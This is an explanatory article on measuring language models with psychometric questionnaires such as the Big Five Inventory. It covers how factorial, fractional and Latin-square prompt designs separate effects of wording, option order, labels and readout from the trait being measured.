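# Factorial prompt design and confounds in psychometric testing of language models

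## What a questionnaire measures and how one is put to a language model

Psychometrics is the science of measuring mental attributes such as intelligence, personality and values, mostly with standard tests and questionnaires. In the 2020s researchers began giving these questionnaires to large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, and reporting the results as a model's personality, values or moral outlook. But features of the prompt also affect the scores. For example, lettering the answer options instead of numbering them, or rewording the instructions, can change a score. When such a feature varies together with the trait under study, researchers cannot tell from the data which of the two changed the answer, and the feature is called a confound. Researchers can address this with factorial prompt design, a method from experimental statistics in which they vary several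 features of the prompt in combination and estimate the effect of each separately from that of the trait.

A favourite instrument in this work is the Big Five Inventory, a set of 44 short statements that measures extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness. Its first statement is "Is talkative". On the form for human respondents, which the PhenX Toolkit's *Protocol* for personality traits reproduces, the statement completes the phrase "I see myself as someone who...", and the person ticks one of five boxes from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". A model has no form to tick. It receives a string of text, the prompt, and the whole test has to fit into that string. Here is a prompt of the kind that Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026), in *The Unsampled Truth*, gave to 13 small models, shortened and partly reworded:

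> You are Antonia Crockett, 28, a tech-savvy DIY enthusiast with a love of yoga and street photography. You will see a statement about yourself. Rate how far you agree with it on this scale: 1 = strongly disagree, 2 = disagree, 3 = neutral, 4 = agree, 5 = strongly agree. Statement: "Is talkative". Reply with the number only and add no explanation.

The prompt has seven parts, and a researcher could reasonably have written each of them differently.

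| Part | In the example | An equivalent version |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | "You are Antonia Crockett, 28..." | The same person in other words |
| Task instruction | Rate how far you agree | Say how accurately the statement describes you |
| Item | "Is talkative" | "Has a lot to say" |
| Option labels | 1 to 5 | A to E, or I to V |
| Option text | "neutral" for the midpoint | "neither disagree nor agree" |
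| Option order | Disagreement first | Agreement first |
| Demand for a bare answer | Reply with the number only | Begin the reply with the number |

Researchers who want the model's default profile leave out the persona. Some also adapt the items. *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models* (Blas, Jia and Ferrara, 2026), for example, rewrites them in the second person. A human reader would take the two versions in each row to mean the same thing. If swapping one for the other still changes the model's answers, Schwager and colleagues call the change a prompt artifact.

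### From answers to a score

An item is one question or statement in a questionnaire, such as "Is talkative". The property it is meant to measure, extraversion, is a construct, which nobody observes directly. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, defined a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". The five ordered answers to an item form a Likert scale, which scorers convert to the numbers 1 to 5.

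The extraversion scale has eight items. Five are forward-keyed, which means that agreement indicates more extraversion, as with "Is talkative". The other three, including the sixth item, "Is reserved", are reverse-keyed because agreement indicates less extraversion. The scorer subtracts the answer to a reverse-keyed item from 6, so a respondent who gives 4 to "Is talkative" and 2 to "Is reserved" earns 4 points on each. The extraversion score is the mean of the eight item scores.

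Cronbach and Meehl were writing about people. Pellert, Lechner and colleagues helped establish the practice of testing models in this way. In *AI Psychometrics* (2024), they apply words like "personality" to models only as a metaphor, because on their account models mimic the traits of the people who wrote the training text. A score can still be useful on those terms, but researchers need to show that the construct exists in a model rather than assume it.

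### Reliability and validity

Reliability is consistency, and Huang, Jiao and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Psychological Scales on Large Language Models*, distinguish two common kinds. Test-retest reliability is the stability of scores over time. They gave the Big Five Inventory to OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo every two weeks from September 2023 to January 2024, a period that spanned two versions of the model, and found no significant change in its mean scores. Internal consistency is the degree to which the items of one scale go together. Its usual index is Cronbach's alpha:

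α = k / (k − 1) × (1 − Σσᵢ² / σ²_total)

Here k is the number of items, σᵢ² is the variance of item i across respondents, and σ²_total is the variance of the respondents' total scores. If the items are unrelated, the variance of the total equals the sum of the item variances, and alpha is 0. If they rise and fall together, the total varies more and alpha approaches 1. If each of the eight extraversion items has a variance of 1 after reverse scoring, and the average correlation between them is 0.3, the item variances sum to 8, the total has a variance of 8 + 56 × 0.3 = 24.8, and alpha is about 0.77. Sixteen items with the same variances and average correlation would give 0.87. Adding items can therefore raise alpha even if they are no more closely related, which is one reason *Making sense of Cronbach's alpha* (Tavakol and Dennick, 2011) urges caution. It cites acceptable values between 0.70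 and 0.95, and warns that a value above 0.90 may mean that several items ask the same question in different words.

Tavakol and Dennick also stress that alpha describes the scores of a particular sample of test-takers. For language models, it is not obvious what that sample is. One model that answers once provides no variance to analyse. The sample could be fifty different models, one model under fifty personas, or one model under fifty wordings of the instructions, and an alpha from one of these samples is no evidence about the others. Alpha can also be misleadingly high when a habit such as preferring one end of the scale moves the scores on many items together.

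Validity is the extent to which a test measures what it should. A test can be reliable without being valid. Suppose that a model answers 5 to every item. A retest will reproduce its answers exactly, and its extraversion score will be 3.5 each time, because the five forward-keyed items count 5 points each and the three reverse-keyed items count 1 each. That score reflects the model's fixed answer and the mix of items in the scoring key, not extraversion. A valid test must still be reliable, because scores that vary at random cannot track a stable trait.

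A test score has construct validity if it reflects the construct it is taken to measure. Cronbach and Meehl illustrate this with an imaginary test whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an examination. The test might measure proneness to anxiety, but it might equally measure academic ambition. It also correlates 0.68 with an established anxiety scale and 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness. Its correlations with social class and vocational aim are negligible, which is evidence against ambition. No single correlation is enough to show which construct the test measures, and a negligible correlation can be as informative as a substantial one.

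### What research on human respondents had established

Survey researchers knew long before language models existed that the form of a question affects the answers. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser's 1981 book *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* drew on experiments in which randomly chosen parts of a sample received different versions of a question. In the best-known case, more Americans would not "allow" speeches against democracy than would "forbid" them, although both answers amount to the same policy.

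The order of the options matters too. *An Evaluation of a Cognitive Theory of Response-Order Effects in Survey Measurement* (Krosnick and Alwin, 1987) reports an experiment in the 1984 General Social Survey, a large American survey. Respondents picked the most desirable qualities in a child from a list of 13, and the order of the list varied between respondents. They favoured qualities near the top, a primacy effect that was strongest among those with low cognitive sophistication. Reordering the list also changed the correlations between items but left the underlying dimension of values essentially intact. A change of format can therefore distort individual answers without destroying everything a questionnaire measures.

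Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, argued that every test is a "trait-method unit", and that scores vary with the method as well as with the trait. In one of their examples, which used 1934 data on schoolchildren, two different traits measured by the same method correlated much more strongly than one trait measured by two methods. Classmates' ratings of courtesy correlated 0.74 with their ratings of honesty, but only 0.13 with courtesy as measured by a word-association test.

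Campbell and Fiske therefore defined reliability as agreement between very similar ways of measuring a trait, and validity as agreement between very different ways. This distinction suits language models well. A thousand repetitions of one prompt share every peculiarity of that prompt, so agreement among them shows reliability, not validity. The same reasoning applies to a result in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026), where a single dimension accounted for 47.1% of the variance between 50 models across 45 human questionnaires. The traits that distinguish people may not distinguish models, or the models may differ in how they react to questionnaires as such. Scores from one neutral style of prompting cannot separate these explanations.

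### Three ways to read an answer

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and a program produces text by picking tokens one after another. Unlike a tick in a box, which needs no interpretation, this process requires researchers to decide how to take an answer from it. The method they choose is called the readout.

The first option is to use the probabilities themselves. Schwager and colleagues read the probability of each option label at the point where the answer should begin. Suppose the labels 1 to 5 receive 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.40 and 0.15. These add up to 0.85, and the remainder lies on other tokens, such as the "Sure" that opens a chatty reply. Dividing each figure by 0.85 gives a complete distribution with a mean of about 3.6. In most of the model families they tested, 10% to 15% of the probability fell outside the options,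 and in two of the models more than 30% did. This method preserves the model's uncertainty, which a bare "4" would hide. Pellert and colleagues used a similar method with models that estimate whether one sentence follows from another, recording how strongly each worded option followed from the item.

Alternatively, the model generates the answer code itself, such as "4", and a program records it. Repeating the request with random sampling also yields a distribution. Some researchers restrict the model's vocabulary so that only a valid option can appear. Others let the model reply in free text and assign the reply to an option afterwards, and the accuracy of that assignment matters a good deal. In *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024), simple string matching classified free-text replies to opinion questions correctly 55% of the time, while a specially trained classifier did so 99%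 of the time.

These readouts can disagree about the same model. Wang and colleagues compared the most probable first token with the written reply and found a different choice in 66.2% of cases for the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, Meta's 2023 chat model, and in 13.3% for the 70-billion version. Refusals to answer explained part of the gap, as did imitation of examples in the prompt. When the prompt contained a formatting example ending in "Answer: C", the most probable first token for the largest Llama was C about 85% of the time, while its written replies were more evenly spread across the options.

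The problem persists in newer models. In *Survey Response Generation*, Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025) produced 32 million simulated survey answers with ten open-weight models and eight readouts. They presented the answer options with and without labels, and in original and reversed order, then measured how well a model's answers agreed across the versions using Fleiss's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. For models of 32 to 70 billion parameters, kappa was 0.27 with first-token probabilities, 0.74 with a restricted answer code and 0.76 with free text that the model then classified. They aimed to predict real people's answers, so the figures may not carry over exactly to tests of a model's own profile. But the results suggest that much of a model's apparent sensitivity to option format comes from the readout. In *Look at the Text* (2024), written answers were also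 more robust to prompt changes than first-token probabilities, except in the one model where the two mostly matched.

### How a model differs from a human respondent

Classical test theory, the mathematics behind alpha, treats every item as an independent repetition of one measurement. *Scale validation in applied health research* notes that people cannot satisfy this assumption unless something restores them to their earlier state after each answer. A model comes much closer because each new request starts from the same weights and carries no memory of the last, so a researcher can put one item to it in thousands of different prompts. This independence disappears when several items share a prompt. Huang and colleagues sent between 17 and 27 items at a time, in random order, to imitate a person filling in a questionnaire, so any answer could depend on those around it.

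The test may also have been in a model's training data. Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, examined 21 models on four well-known inventories. When the key word of an item was blanked out, OpenAI's GPT-5 restored it 79% of the time, compared with an average of 39%. GPT-5 matched items to traits almost without error and could identify how many points each option earns, including on reverse-keyed items. When told to produce a particular score, it missed by 0.10 points on average, while random answers on a five-point scale would miss by about 1.7.

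Not all of this is memory, since a model can work out from the words alone that "Is talkative" concerns extraversion. When the models had to reproduce items from only the inventory's name and the item's number, their versions were no more similar to the originals than a general definition of the trait was (0.31 against 0.32), though GPT-5 reached 0.56. The results establish that many models could recognise the test and answer accordingly, but hitting a target on request does not show that a model aims at one unasked. Huang and colleagues reworded their items to guard against recognition. Rewording prevents the recall of exact sentences, but it does little to disguise a trait that is obvious in any wording.

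The last difference matters most for experimental design. A human respondent exists before the questionnaire arrives, whereas Antonia Crockett consists of a sentence at the top of a prompt. As Schwager and colleagues point out, the prompt and the model's weights together are both the measuring instrument and the respondent. The model conditions on all of the text, with no separation between the words that describe the trait and those that organise the test. A new instruction might therefore change how the question reads or who is answering it. This problem remains even without a persona, because an opening such as "You are participating in a psychological evaluation" still sets a scene and assigns a role. Researchers cannot tell from a single answer which part of the prompt produced it. They have to vary the parts in combination, because the effect of one may depend on the wording of another.

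## How crossed prompt sets are built and how fast they grow

To vary the parts of a prompt in combination, a researcher first decides which features to change and how. Each feature is a factor, each version of a feature is a level, and a combination that takes one level from every factor is a cell. Two wordings of an item and two orders of its answer options, for instance, make four cells. A design that tests every cell is a full factorial design. Building one takes five steps:

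1. List the factors, meaning the features of the prompt that might move the answer.
2. Write levels for each factor that a reader would take to mean the same thing.
3. Check that they do mean the same thing.
4. Form the Cartesian product, which is the set of all combinations of levels. A short program does this by filling the slots of a template.
5. Fix the number of repeats in each cell, the readout and the treatment of invalid answers before collecting any data.

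Huang and colleagues varied five factors in their test of the Big Five Inventory: instruction, item wording, language, option labels and option order. They took five instructions from earlier papers and had GPT-4-Turbo write four new versions of the items, which they read to check for duplicates and changes of meaning. They used Google Translate and DeepL to add nine more languages and checked a random sample of the translations. In Korean, Google Translate had turned "a little agree" into a phrase meaning "hardly agree", an error that would have looked like an effect of language if they had missed it.

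Each factor should also change only one thing. In Huang and colleagues' ascending version, 1 means strong disagreement, and in their descending version, 1 means strong agreement. Switching versions moves agreement to the top of the list and also reverses the meaning of the numbers, so an apparent order effect could come from either change. Separating the two requires one factor for the order of the options and another for how they are numbered.

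Researchers often counterbalance prompts, using each order or label assignment equally often so that its effect cancels in the average. This works only if they convert every answer back to its meaning before averaging. A model that strongly agrees in both of the versions above answers 5 and then 1, and the raw mean of 3 would wrongly suggest neutrality. *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (2026) presents pairs of questions in both orders and with both assignments of the letters A and B, and converts all probabilities back to the options' meanings before pooling them.

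Repeating the same prompt shows how much the answers vary on their own. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, models received three items twice with identical prompt content, and the two answers matched in only 70.5% of valid pairs. A researcher who ran each cell once could easily mistake this variation for an effect of wording. Generated answers therefore need several draws per cell, while option probabilities need only one pass.

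The rule for invalid answers can matter as much. In *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2025) discard a whole questionnaire run if any answer is invalid. If 1% of answers were invalid, independently of one another, that rule would remove about 36% of 44-item runs. Invalid answers may also cluster in certain cells, which would leave the design unbalanced.

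### The number of cells

The number of cells is the product of the numbers of levels. Huang and colleagues had 5 instructions, 5 item wordings, 10 languages, 5 label formats and 2 option orders:

5 × 5 × 10 × 5 × 2 = 2,500

Schwager and colleagues used five versions each of the persona description, the instruction, the item and the option labels, which makes 5⁴ = 625 prompts for one persona and one item. Using five personas raises this to 3,125 prompts per item, and using all 44 items of the Big Five Inventory raises it to 137,500 per model. Another factor with two levels would have doubled that total.

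The number of texts to write grows much more slowly than the number of prompts, because the texts for each factor are added rather than multiplied. Schwager and colleagues' design combines 220 item wordings, 25 persona descriptions, 5 instructions and 5 sets of labels, so 255 texts produce all 137,500 prompts. But a single faulty paraphrase affects 625 of the 3,125 prompts for its item, so it is worth checking the texts before combining them.

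Order grows faster than any other factor. Reversing five options gives 2 orders, while permuting them freely gives 5! = 120. Using all 120 would have raised Huang and colleagues' count from 2,500 to 150,000. There is little reason to do this for a Likert scale, since the other 118 orders scramble the scale in ways no ordinary questionnaire does. The 44 items can appear in 44! orders, roughly 2.7 × 10⁵⁴, so researchers can run only a tiny sample, such as the 250 that Tosato and colleagues drew at random.

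Sending each item in a fresh request removes item order as a factor. *CAPE* (2025), a framework for testing personality in conversation, rejects this solution because isolated questions ignore the effect of earlier exchanges. Both approaches are defensible for different purposes, but a score from isolated items may not hold in the middle of a conversation.

### Main effects and interactions

Suppose a model answers one item in four cells. The figures below are invented means over many repeats, and 5 always stands for strong agreement.

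| | Ascending options | Descending options | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 3.8 | 3.6 | 3.7 |
| Paraphrase | 3.8 | 2.4 | 3.1 |
| Mean | 3.8 | 3.0 | 3.4 |

A main effect is the average change in the answer when one factor changes, across all levels of the other factors. The main effect of the paraphrase is 3.1 − 3.7 = −0.6, and the main effect of descending order is 3.0 − 3.8 = −0.8.

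An interaction is the extent to which the effect of one factor depends on the level of another. Descending order lowers the score by 0.2 with the original wording and by 1.4 with the paraphrase, so the two effects differ by −1.2. Woods and Lewis (2015), in *Design of Experiments for Screening*, define the interaction as half of this difference, −0.6, which puts it on the same scale as a main effect. But in a regression that codes the two levels of each factor as −1 and +1, the coefficients are half the size of these effects, so the interaction coefficient is −0.3.

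A researcher who changes one feature at a time, starting from the original wording with ascending options, would find that the paraphrase alone changes nothing and that descending order alone lowers the score by 0.2. The researcher would conclude that the paraphrase has no effect, and would add the two changes to predict 3.6 for the fourth cell, where the actual score is 2.4. Someone who started from the fourth cell would find that restoring the original wording adds 1.2 and restoring ascending order adds 1.4, and would predict 5.0 for the first cell, where the actual score is 3.8.

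Main effects can also mislead when the interaction is this large. The paraphrase has an effect of 0 in one column and −1.2 in the other, so its main effect of −0.6 matches neither. The results should therefore include the cell means.

*Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) crosses three factors with three levels each, giving 27 conditions. It measures interaction as the actual result minus the result predicted by adding up the separate changes, which is −1.2 in the example above. With three factors, the paper calls this difference a three-way interaction, but it also contains the interactions between each pair of factors, so a large value does not show which combination is responsible.

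Crossing also makes better use of the data. With 400 requests spread over four cells, each main effect compares 200 answers with 200 others, because every answer counts towards both effects. Changing one feature at a time would split the same 400 requests into three cells of about 133, and each comparison would use only two of those cells. The disadvantage of crossing is that it needs more cells. *CAPE* has five factors with three variants each and makes three runs per variant, which takes 45 runs at most. A full crossing of the same factors would have 243 cells.

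### Running part of the design

A fractional factorial design tests a chosen subset of the cells, which loses some information. Suppose the example gains a third factor, the option labels, which are either numbers or letters and have no effect. The full design now has eight cells, and Pashley and Bind (2021), in *Causal Inference for Multiple Non-Randomized Treatments using Fractional Factorial Designs*, describe a standard way to pick four of them. The researcher codes the levels of each factor as −1 and +1, lists every combination of the first two factors, and multiplies their columns to get the levels of the third.

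| Wording (A) | Order (B) | Labels (C = A × B) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (−1) | Ascending (−1) | Letters (+1) | 3.8 |
| Original (−1) | Descending (+1) | Numbers (−1) | 3.6 |
| Paraphrase (+1) | Ascending (−1) | Numbers (−1) | 3.8 |
| Paraphrase (+1) | Descending (+1) | Letters (+1) | 2.4 |

The two cells with letters average 3.1 and the two with numbers average 3.7, so letters seem to lower the score by 0.6, although they have no effect. The −0.6 is the interaction between wording and order, in Woods and Lewis's halved form. The labels and that interaction have the same column, so no calculation on these four cells can separate them.

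Two effects are aliased when a design leaves out the cells that would separate them, so one estimate combines both. Here the effect of wording is also aliased with the interaction of order and labels, and the effect of order with the interaction of wording and labels. Rosenbaum and Zubizarreta (2024) point out in *Effect Aliasing in Observational Studies* that running the same four cells more often does not remove the ambiguity.

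In the four omitted cells, letters would have appeared to raise the score by 0.6. Chen (2026), in *The precision of fractional factorial designs under randomization*, proves that choosing the fraction at random makes the estimate unbiased. Here the two possible estimates, +0.6 and −0.6, average to the true value of zero. But the researcher runs only one half, so the estimate is off by 0.6 whichever half is chosen.

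Designs with more factors allow safer fractions. Woods and Lewis give an example that uses eight of the 16 cells for four two-level factors, with the fourth column equal to the product of the other three. Each main effect then merges with a three-factor interaction, which is less likely to be large. The two-factor interactions merge in pairs: AB with CD, AC with BD, and AD with BC. Statisticians grade fractions by resolution, which indicates how serious the merging is.

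| Resolution | Main effects can merge with | Two-factor interactions can merge with | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| III | Two-factor interactions | Main effects | 4 of 8 cells, three factors |
| IV | Three-factor interactions | Each other | 8 of 16 cells, four factors |
| V | Four-factor interactions | Three-factor interactions | 16 of 32 cells, five factors |

The argument for fractional designs rests on the effect hierarchy principle, which holds that main effects and two-factor interactions are more likely to matter than interactions of many factors. Woods and Lewis cite substantial evidence for this from physical experiments, but prompts may behave differently. Schwager and colleagues' main effects left some variation unexplained, and they attribute large parts of it to interactions between prompt components. A resolution III design is a poor choice when such interactions matter, because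 it depends on two-factor interactions being negligible.

Running only a fraction of the combinations also saves less in prompt experiments than elsewhere, because a new cell needs only a request with different text. In *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026), each cell was a small language model that the researchers had to train, so they ran 16 of the 32 combinations of five design changes. *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions* (2026) describes ENACT, an experiment on feedback from clinical audits that, for logistical reasons, spread 638 health-service staff over 32 of 64 combinations.

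With five two-level factors and a budget of 3,200 requests, a researcher can send 100 requests to each of the 32 cells in the full design or 200 to each of the 16 cells in a half fraction. Every main effect compares 1,600 answers with 1,600 others in both designs. Chen gives the general result for experiments that assign units to cells at random: with the number of units fixed, putting more in each cell does not in itself reduce the variance. (The true variance of a fraction can be lower on average if the aliased effects differ between units, but the usual variance estimate does not reflect this.) A researcher who can run every cell should therefore prefer the full design with fewer repeats. Fractions make sense when even one pass through the full design is too expensive, as 137,500 prompts may be with a large commercial model.

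Cells can also go missing unintentionally, for example when a model refuses to answer under one combination of persona and instruction. Pashley and Bind warn that a regression then relies on assumptions that are not always visible, such as the absence of an interaction, to make up for the missing data. They recommend working out which design the remaining cells form and which effects it can still separate.

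Prompt experiments need a different design when a prompt can hold only a few optional components, such as worked examples or instructions to check the answer, before its length harms performance. Xie, Lekivetz and Deng (2026) address this case in *TCARD*. If each prompt must contain exactly three of eight components, only 56 of the 256 on-off combinations remain, and the usual fractional designs no longer apply. Xie and colleagues instead choose prompts so that the number of appearances is as equal as possible across components, and likewise across pairs of components. This limit seldom applies to questionnaire prompts, since every one needs an instruction, an item and a set of options.

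### Latin squares and random samples

For orders, the usual economy is a Latin square, a set of n sequences of n elements in which each element occupies each position once. A Williams square adds a second kind of balance, in which each element directly follows every other element exactly once. Here is one for four items:

| Sequence | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | D | C |
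| 2 | B | C | A | D |
| 3 | C | D | B | A |
| 4 | D | A | C | B |

These four sequences stand in for all 24. Vega-Barbas, Mora-Valenciano and colleagues (2026), in *Sixteen models, fewer than two voices*, used a Williams square when they asked 16 models to interpret psychotherapy cases with a list of ten therapeutic frameworks. The list has 3,628,800 possible orders. They used ten of these orders, three times each for every case, and gave all the models the same ten.

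A questionnaire of 44 items would need 44 sequences, and one with an odd number of items needs two squares. A Williams square balances only position and immediate neighbours. If an item about depression affects the answer to one five places later, the square does not balance that influence.

Random orders are simpler to produce than Latin squares but spread items less evenly across positions. With 44 random orders of 44 items, any given item has a 36% chance of never coming first. *ReVISit 2* (2025), which presents software for running experiments online, recommends Latin squares for this reason in studies with few participants and many conditions. With the 250 orders that Tosato and colleagues drew, the chance falls to 0.3%, so random orders are good enough.

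Sometimes only certain orders make sense. *Design and analysis for constrained order-of-addition experiments* (2025) gives the example of a questionnaire that must proceed from easy to medium to difficult questions. With three questions at each level, the constraint cuts the number of orders from 362,880 to 216.

A Latin square can also serve as a fraction for factors with more than two levels. If the rows stand for five instructions, the columns for five item wordings and the letters for five sets of labels, the square uses 25 of the 125 cells, and every pair of levels from different factors appears together exactly once. As in the half fraction of three factors, each main effect is confounded with interactions between the other factors.

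The remaining option is to sample cells at random. A sample of 250 from Huang and colleagues' 2,500 would contain about 125 prompts for each option order, 25 for each language and 5 for each pairing of a language with an instruction. No two main effects are completely confounded, and the researcher can enlarge the sample later without changing the design. But the factors become slightly correlated by chance, typically by about 0.06 for two factors with two levels each across 250 prompts. Each combination of levels from three factors would appear in only one to five prompts on average, so estimates of interactions among three or more factors would be imprecise. *Probabilistic Factorial Experimental Design for Combinatorial Interventions* (2025) generalizes this approach, using chosen "dosages" to determine whether the random design resembles a full factorial or a fraction.

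### When a paraphrase is a new question

All of these designs assume that the levels of a factor mean the same thing. This is easy to accept for option labels, since "B" and "2" have no content of their own, but much less certain for items. *CAPE* rewords "Worry about things" as "Have anxiety about situations" and "Stress over issues", and its developers checked the versions by hand, but anxiety is arguably a stronger word than worry. A person who worries a little could consistently agree with the original and reject the paraphrase. If a model does the same, the change in its answer reflects the content of the question, and a researcher who counts it as a prompt artifact overstates the model's instability.

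Schwager and colleagues' materials contain similar cases. One of their versions of "Is talkative" is "Has a lot to say", which may also be true of a quiet person. In the original description, their persona Antonia Crockett "sometimes procrastinate[s] on financial reviews". In the fifth version, she is under "the heavy weight of economic pressure" and puts human connection above all else, which could affect neuroticism and agreeableness. One of the five instructions also carries content, because it includes an example question about whether the reader likes to spend time with others, which is close to an extraversion item.

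They defend their set on three grounds. First, by equivalent prompts they mean only ones that researchers might realistically write. Second, the versions whose equivalence is most debatable, those of the item and the persona, generally changed the answers less than the labels and instructions did. Third, exact equivalence would defeat the purpose, because a model would give identical answers to prompts it could not tell apart. The second argument is the strongest, since it means that doubtful paraphrases cannot account for their main finding. The third conflates having the same meaning with being indistinguishable to a model. Two sentences can mean the same to a reader and still be different strings to a model, and a test of prompt artifacts needs such pairs.

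Tosato and colleagues distinguish more clearly between paraphrasing an item and changing its meaning. They used a language model to produce 100 paraphrases of each item, which two of the researchers checked and improved. Separately, they adapted items that presuppose a human life, so that "Is depressed, blue" became "Focuses on negative aspects". The original describes a mood and the adaptation describes a habit of attention, and a respondent could have either without the other. They therefore treated the adapted items as a new questionnaire whose validity still had to be shown.

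Checking hundreds of paraphrases by hand is slow, so researchers increasingly use another model to do it. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) asks a judge model whether two questions are interchangeable in the same context and carry the same assumptions. This should catch an added condition or a lost negation. It is less suited to catching differences of strength, such as between "worry" and "anxiety", which matter on a five-point scale even when two questions have the same topic and intent. The judge may also miss the same differences as the model under test.

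A better but more expensive check is to give each version to a random half of a human sample. If people's mean answers also differ, the two wordings probably differ in meaning, or at least the change affects people as well as models. The "forbid" and "allow" questions would fail this test. Huang and colleagues accept that rewording and translation may damage the reliability and validity of the original scale. They reworded anyway because they considered a reliability study of language models insufficient if it ignored prompt variation.

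### Nested wordings and the number of items

Labels and instructions cross with items, so every item can appear with the labels 1 to 5 and again with A to E. Paraphrases nest within items because each one belongs to a single item. For example, "Has a lot to say" is a paraphrase only of "Is talkative". The numbering of paraphrases is arbitrary, so the second paraphrase of "Is talkative" doesn't correspond to the second paraphrase of "Is reserved".

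Using letters instead of numbers is the same change for all 44 items, so its average effect has a clear meaning. The average effect of "paraphrase 2" is clear only if the second paraphrases follow a common rule, such as putting every item in the second person. Otherwise, paraphrases that raise the answer to one item and lower it for another cancel out, and an analysis that treats "paraphrase 2" as a single level can find almost no effect of wording even when wording matters a great deal. Schwager and colleagues avoid this for items by analysing each one separately. Persona descriptions are nested within personas in the same way that paraphrases are nested within items.

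Nesting also explains why adding cells does not make up for having few items. The extraversion scale of the Big Five Inventory has eight items, so using 625 prompts for each would yield 5,000 answers to only eight questions about extraversion. Suppose that the mean answers to all the items that could reasonably measure the trait have a standard deviation of 0.8. A score from eight of them then has a standard error of 0.8/√8, or about 0.28, however many prompts the researcher uses. Halving that error takes 32 items. The error disappears only if the researcher draws conclusions about those eight statements alone and not about extraversion in general.

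Averaging over cells also cannot remove anything that all the cells share, such as clues to what an item measures. In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025), models identified the construct behind established items with average F₁ scores of 0.69 to 0.83, where 1 is perfect. Similarly, Schwager and colleagues never reversed the answer options, so if a model favours whichever option comes first, that preference is present across all 137,500 prompts and in every average over them.

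## Experiments that change one feature of the question

Reversing the answer options is the simplest way to detect a preference for one end of the list. The researcher asks the same question with the options in both orders, matches each answer to the meaning of the chosen option, and compares the two sets. The same procedure can test the effects of labels, wording, scale length and the text before the question.

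### Option order and labels

*Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses* (Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier, 2025) tested nine models on 62 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs. The researchers asked each model every question 25 times in its original form and 25 times in each of 11 altered forms, which makes 62 × 12 × 25 × 9 = 167,400 simulated interviews. The models had to reply with the label of one option.

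One alteration reversed the order of the answer options, so that an answer such as "very important" moved from first place to last. All nine models then chose that answer more often, by between 5% and 2,027%. The largest increase was in Llama 3.1 8B, one of Meta's smaller models. A low starting count can make the percentage very large. For example, a rise from 20 choices to 425 is more than 2,000%. A 2026 version of the study, summarised in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, tested 18 models and found the preference for late options in almost all of them.

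Rupprecht and colleagues had expected a primacy effect like the one Krosnick and Alwin found in people, although people who hear the options read aloud tend to favour those at the end. Reversing the list also moved "Don't know" from last to first, so the result could partly reflect a change in how often the models declined to answer. The paper is also inconsistent about whether each option kept its number or the list was renumbered.

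The nine models date from 2024. Changes to the question affected the larger ones less. The table gives the share of the 62 questions on which a model's distribution of answers was exactly the same before and after a change.

| Change | Llama 3.3 70B | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Options reversed | 50% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Odd number of options made even, or the reverse | 60% | 55% | 27% | 3% |
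| "Don't know" removed | 73% | 76% | 39% | 11% |
| Plea not to refuse added | 82% | 74% | 35% | 11% |

This is a strict measure, and it mixes sensitivity with randomness. Suppose a model picks one option 60% of the time and another 40%, whatever their order. Two batches of 25 answers to an unchanged prompt would have identical counts only about 12% of the time. The smaller models varied more when given the same question repeatedly, so some of their apparent fragility is probably noise. Comparing two batches of answers to the original questions would have shown how much of it was.

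Changing the order can also move a score from one clinical category to another. In *R.U.Psycho?*, Schelb, Garcia and colleagues (2025) gave the Beck Depression Inventory to GPT-4o mini, a Llama model and a Qwen model. The inventory has 21 questions, each with four statements numbered 0 to 3, and higher numbers indicate a higher risk of depression. They collected 250 answers to each question from each model. In the regular order, Qwen scored in the normal range, GPT-4o mini in the range for mild mood disturbance, and Llama in the range for moderate depression.

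They then reversed the statements and renumbered them, so that 3 marked the healthiest answer. After conversion back to the original scale, the scores of GPT-4o mini and Llama dropped enough to change their severity categories, while Qwen's score rose slightly. A tendency to choose statements near the end of the list would explain the two drops, because the last statement is the most depressed in the regular order and the healthiest in the reversed order. A tendency to choose high numbers would explain them equally well. Neither order gives the correct score, and averaging the two scores cancels the bias only if it is equally strong in both orders.

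Earlier work on older models had found a preference for a particular label. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, tested 43 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, on 25 questions from the American Community Survey, which the US Census Bureau runs every year. They read the first-token probabilities of the option letters and averaged them over all possible orders of the answers, or over a large sample when there were too many. In that average, a model without a preference picks every letter equally often. They therefore defined a model's A-bias on a question with k options as

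A-bias = P("A") − 1/k

A model that always answers "A" to a two-option question has an A-bias of 0.5. Every model tested had a substantial bias, and it was strongest in models with a few billion parameters or fewer. The bias remained when the option labelled "A" was no longer at the top, so position alone cannot explain it.

Averaging over orders removed this bias. The adjusted answers of the base models (those without further training to follow instructions) were then split almost evenly on question after question, including whether the respondent had given birth in the past year, to which most Americans answer "no". A model that always picks "A" also produces an even split once the researcher has counterbalanced the options, so what looks like a balanced opinion can mean that the content of the question had no effect. An even split can also make models falsely resemble real people. Across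 several surveys, models seemed to agree best with whichever demographic groups had the most evenly spread answers.

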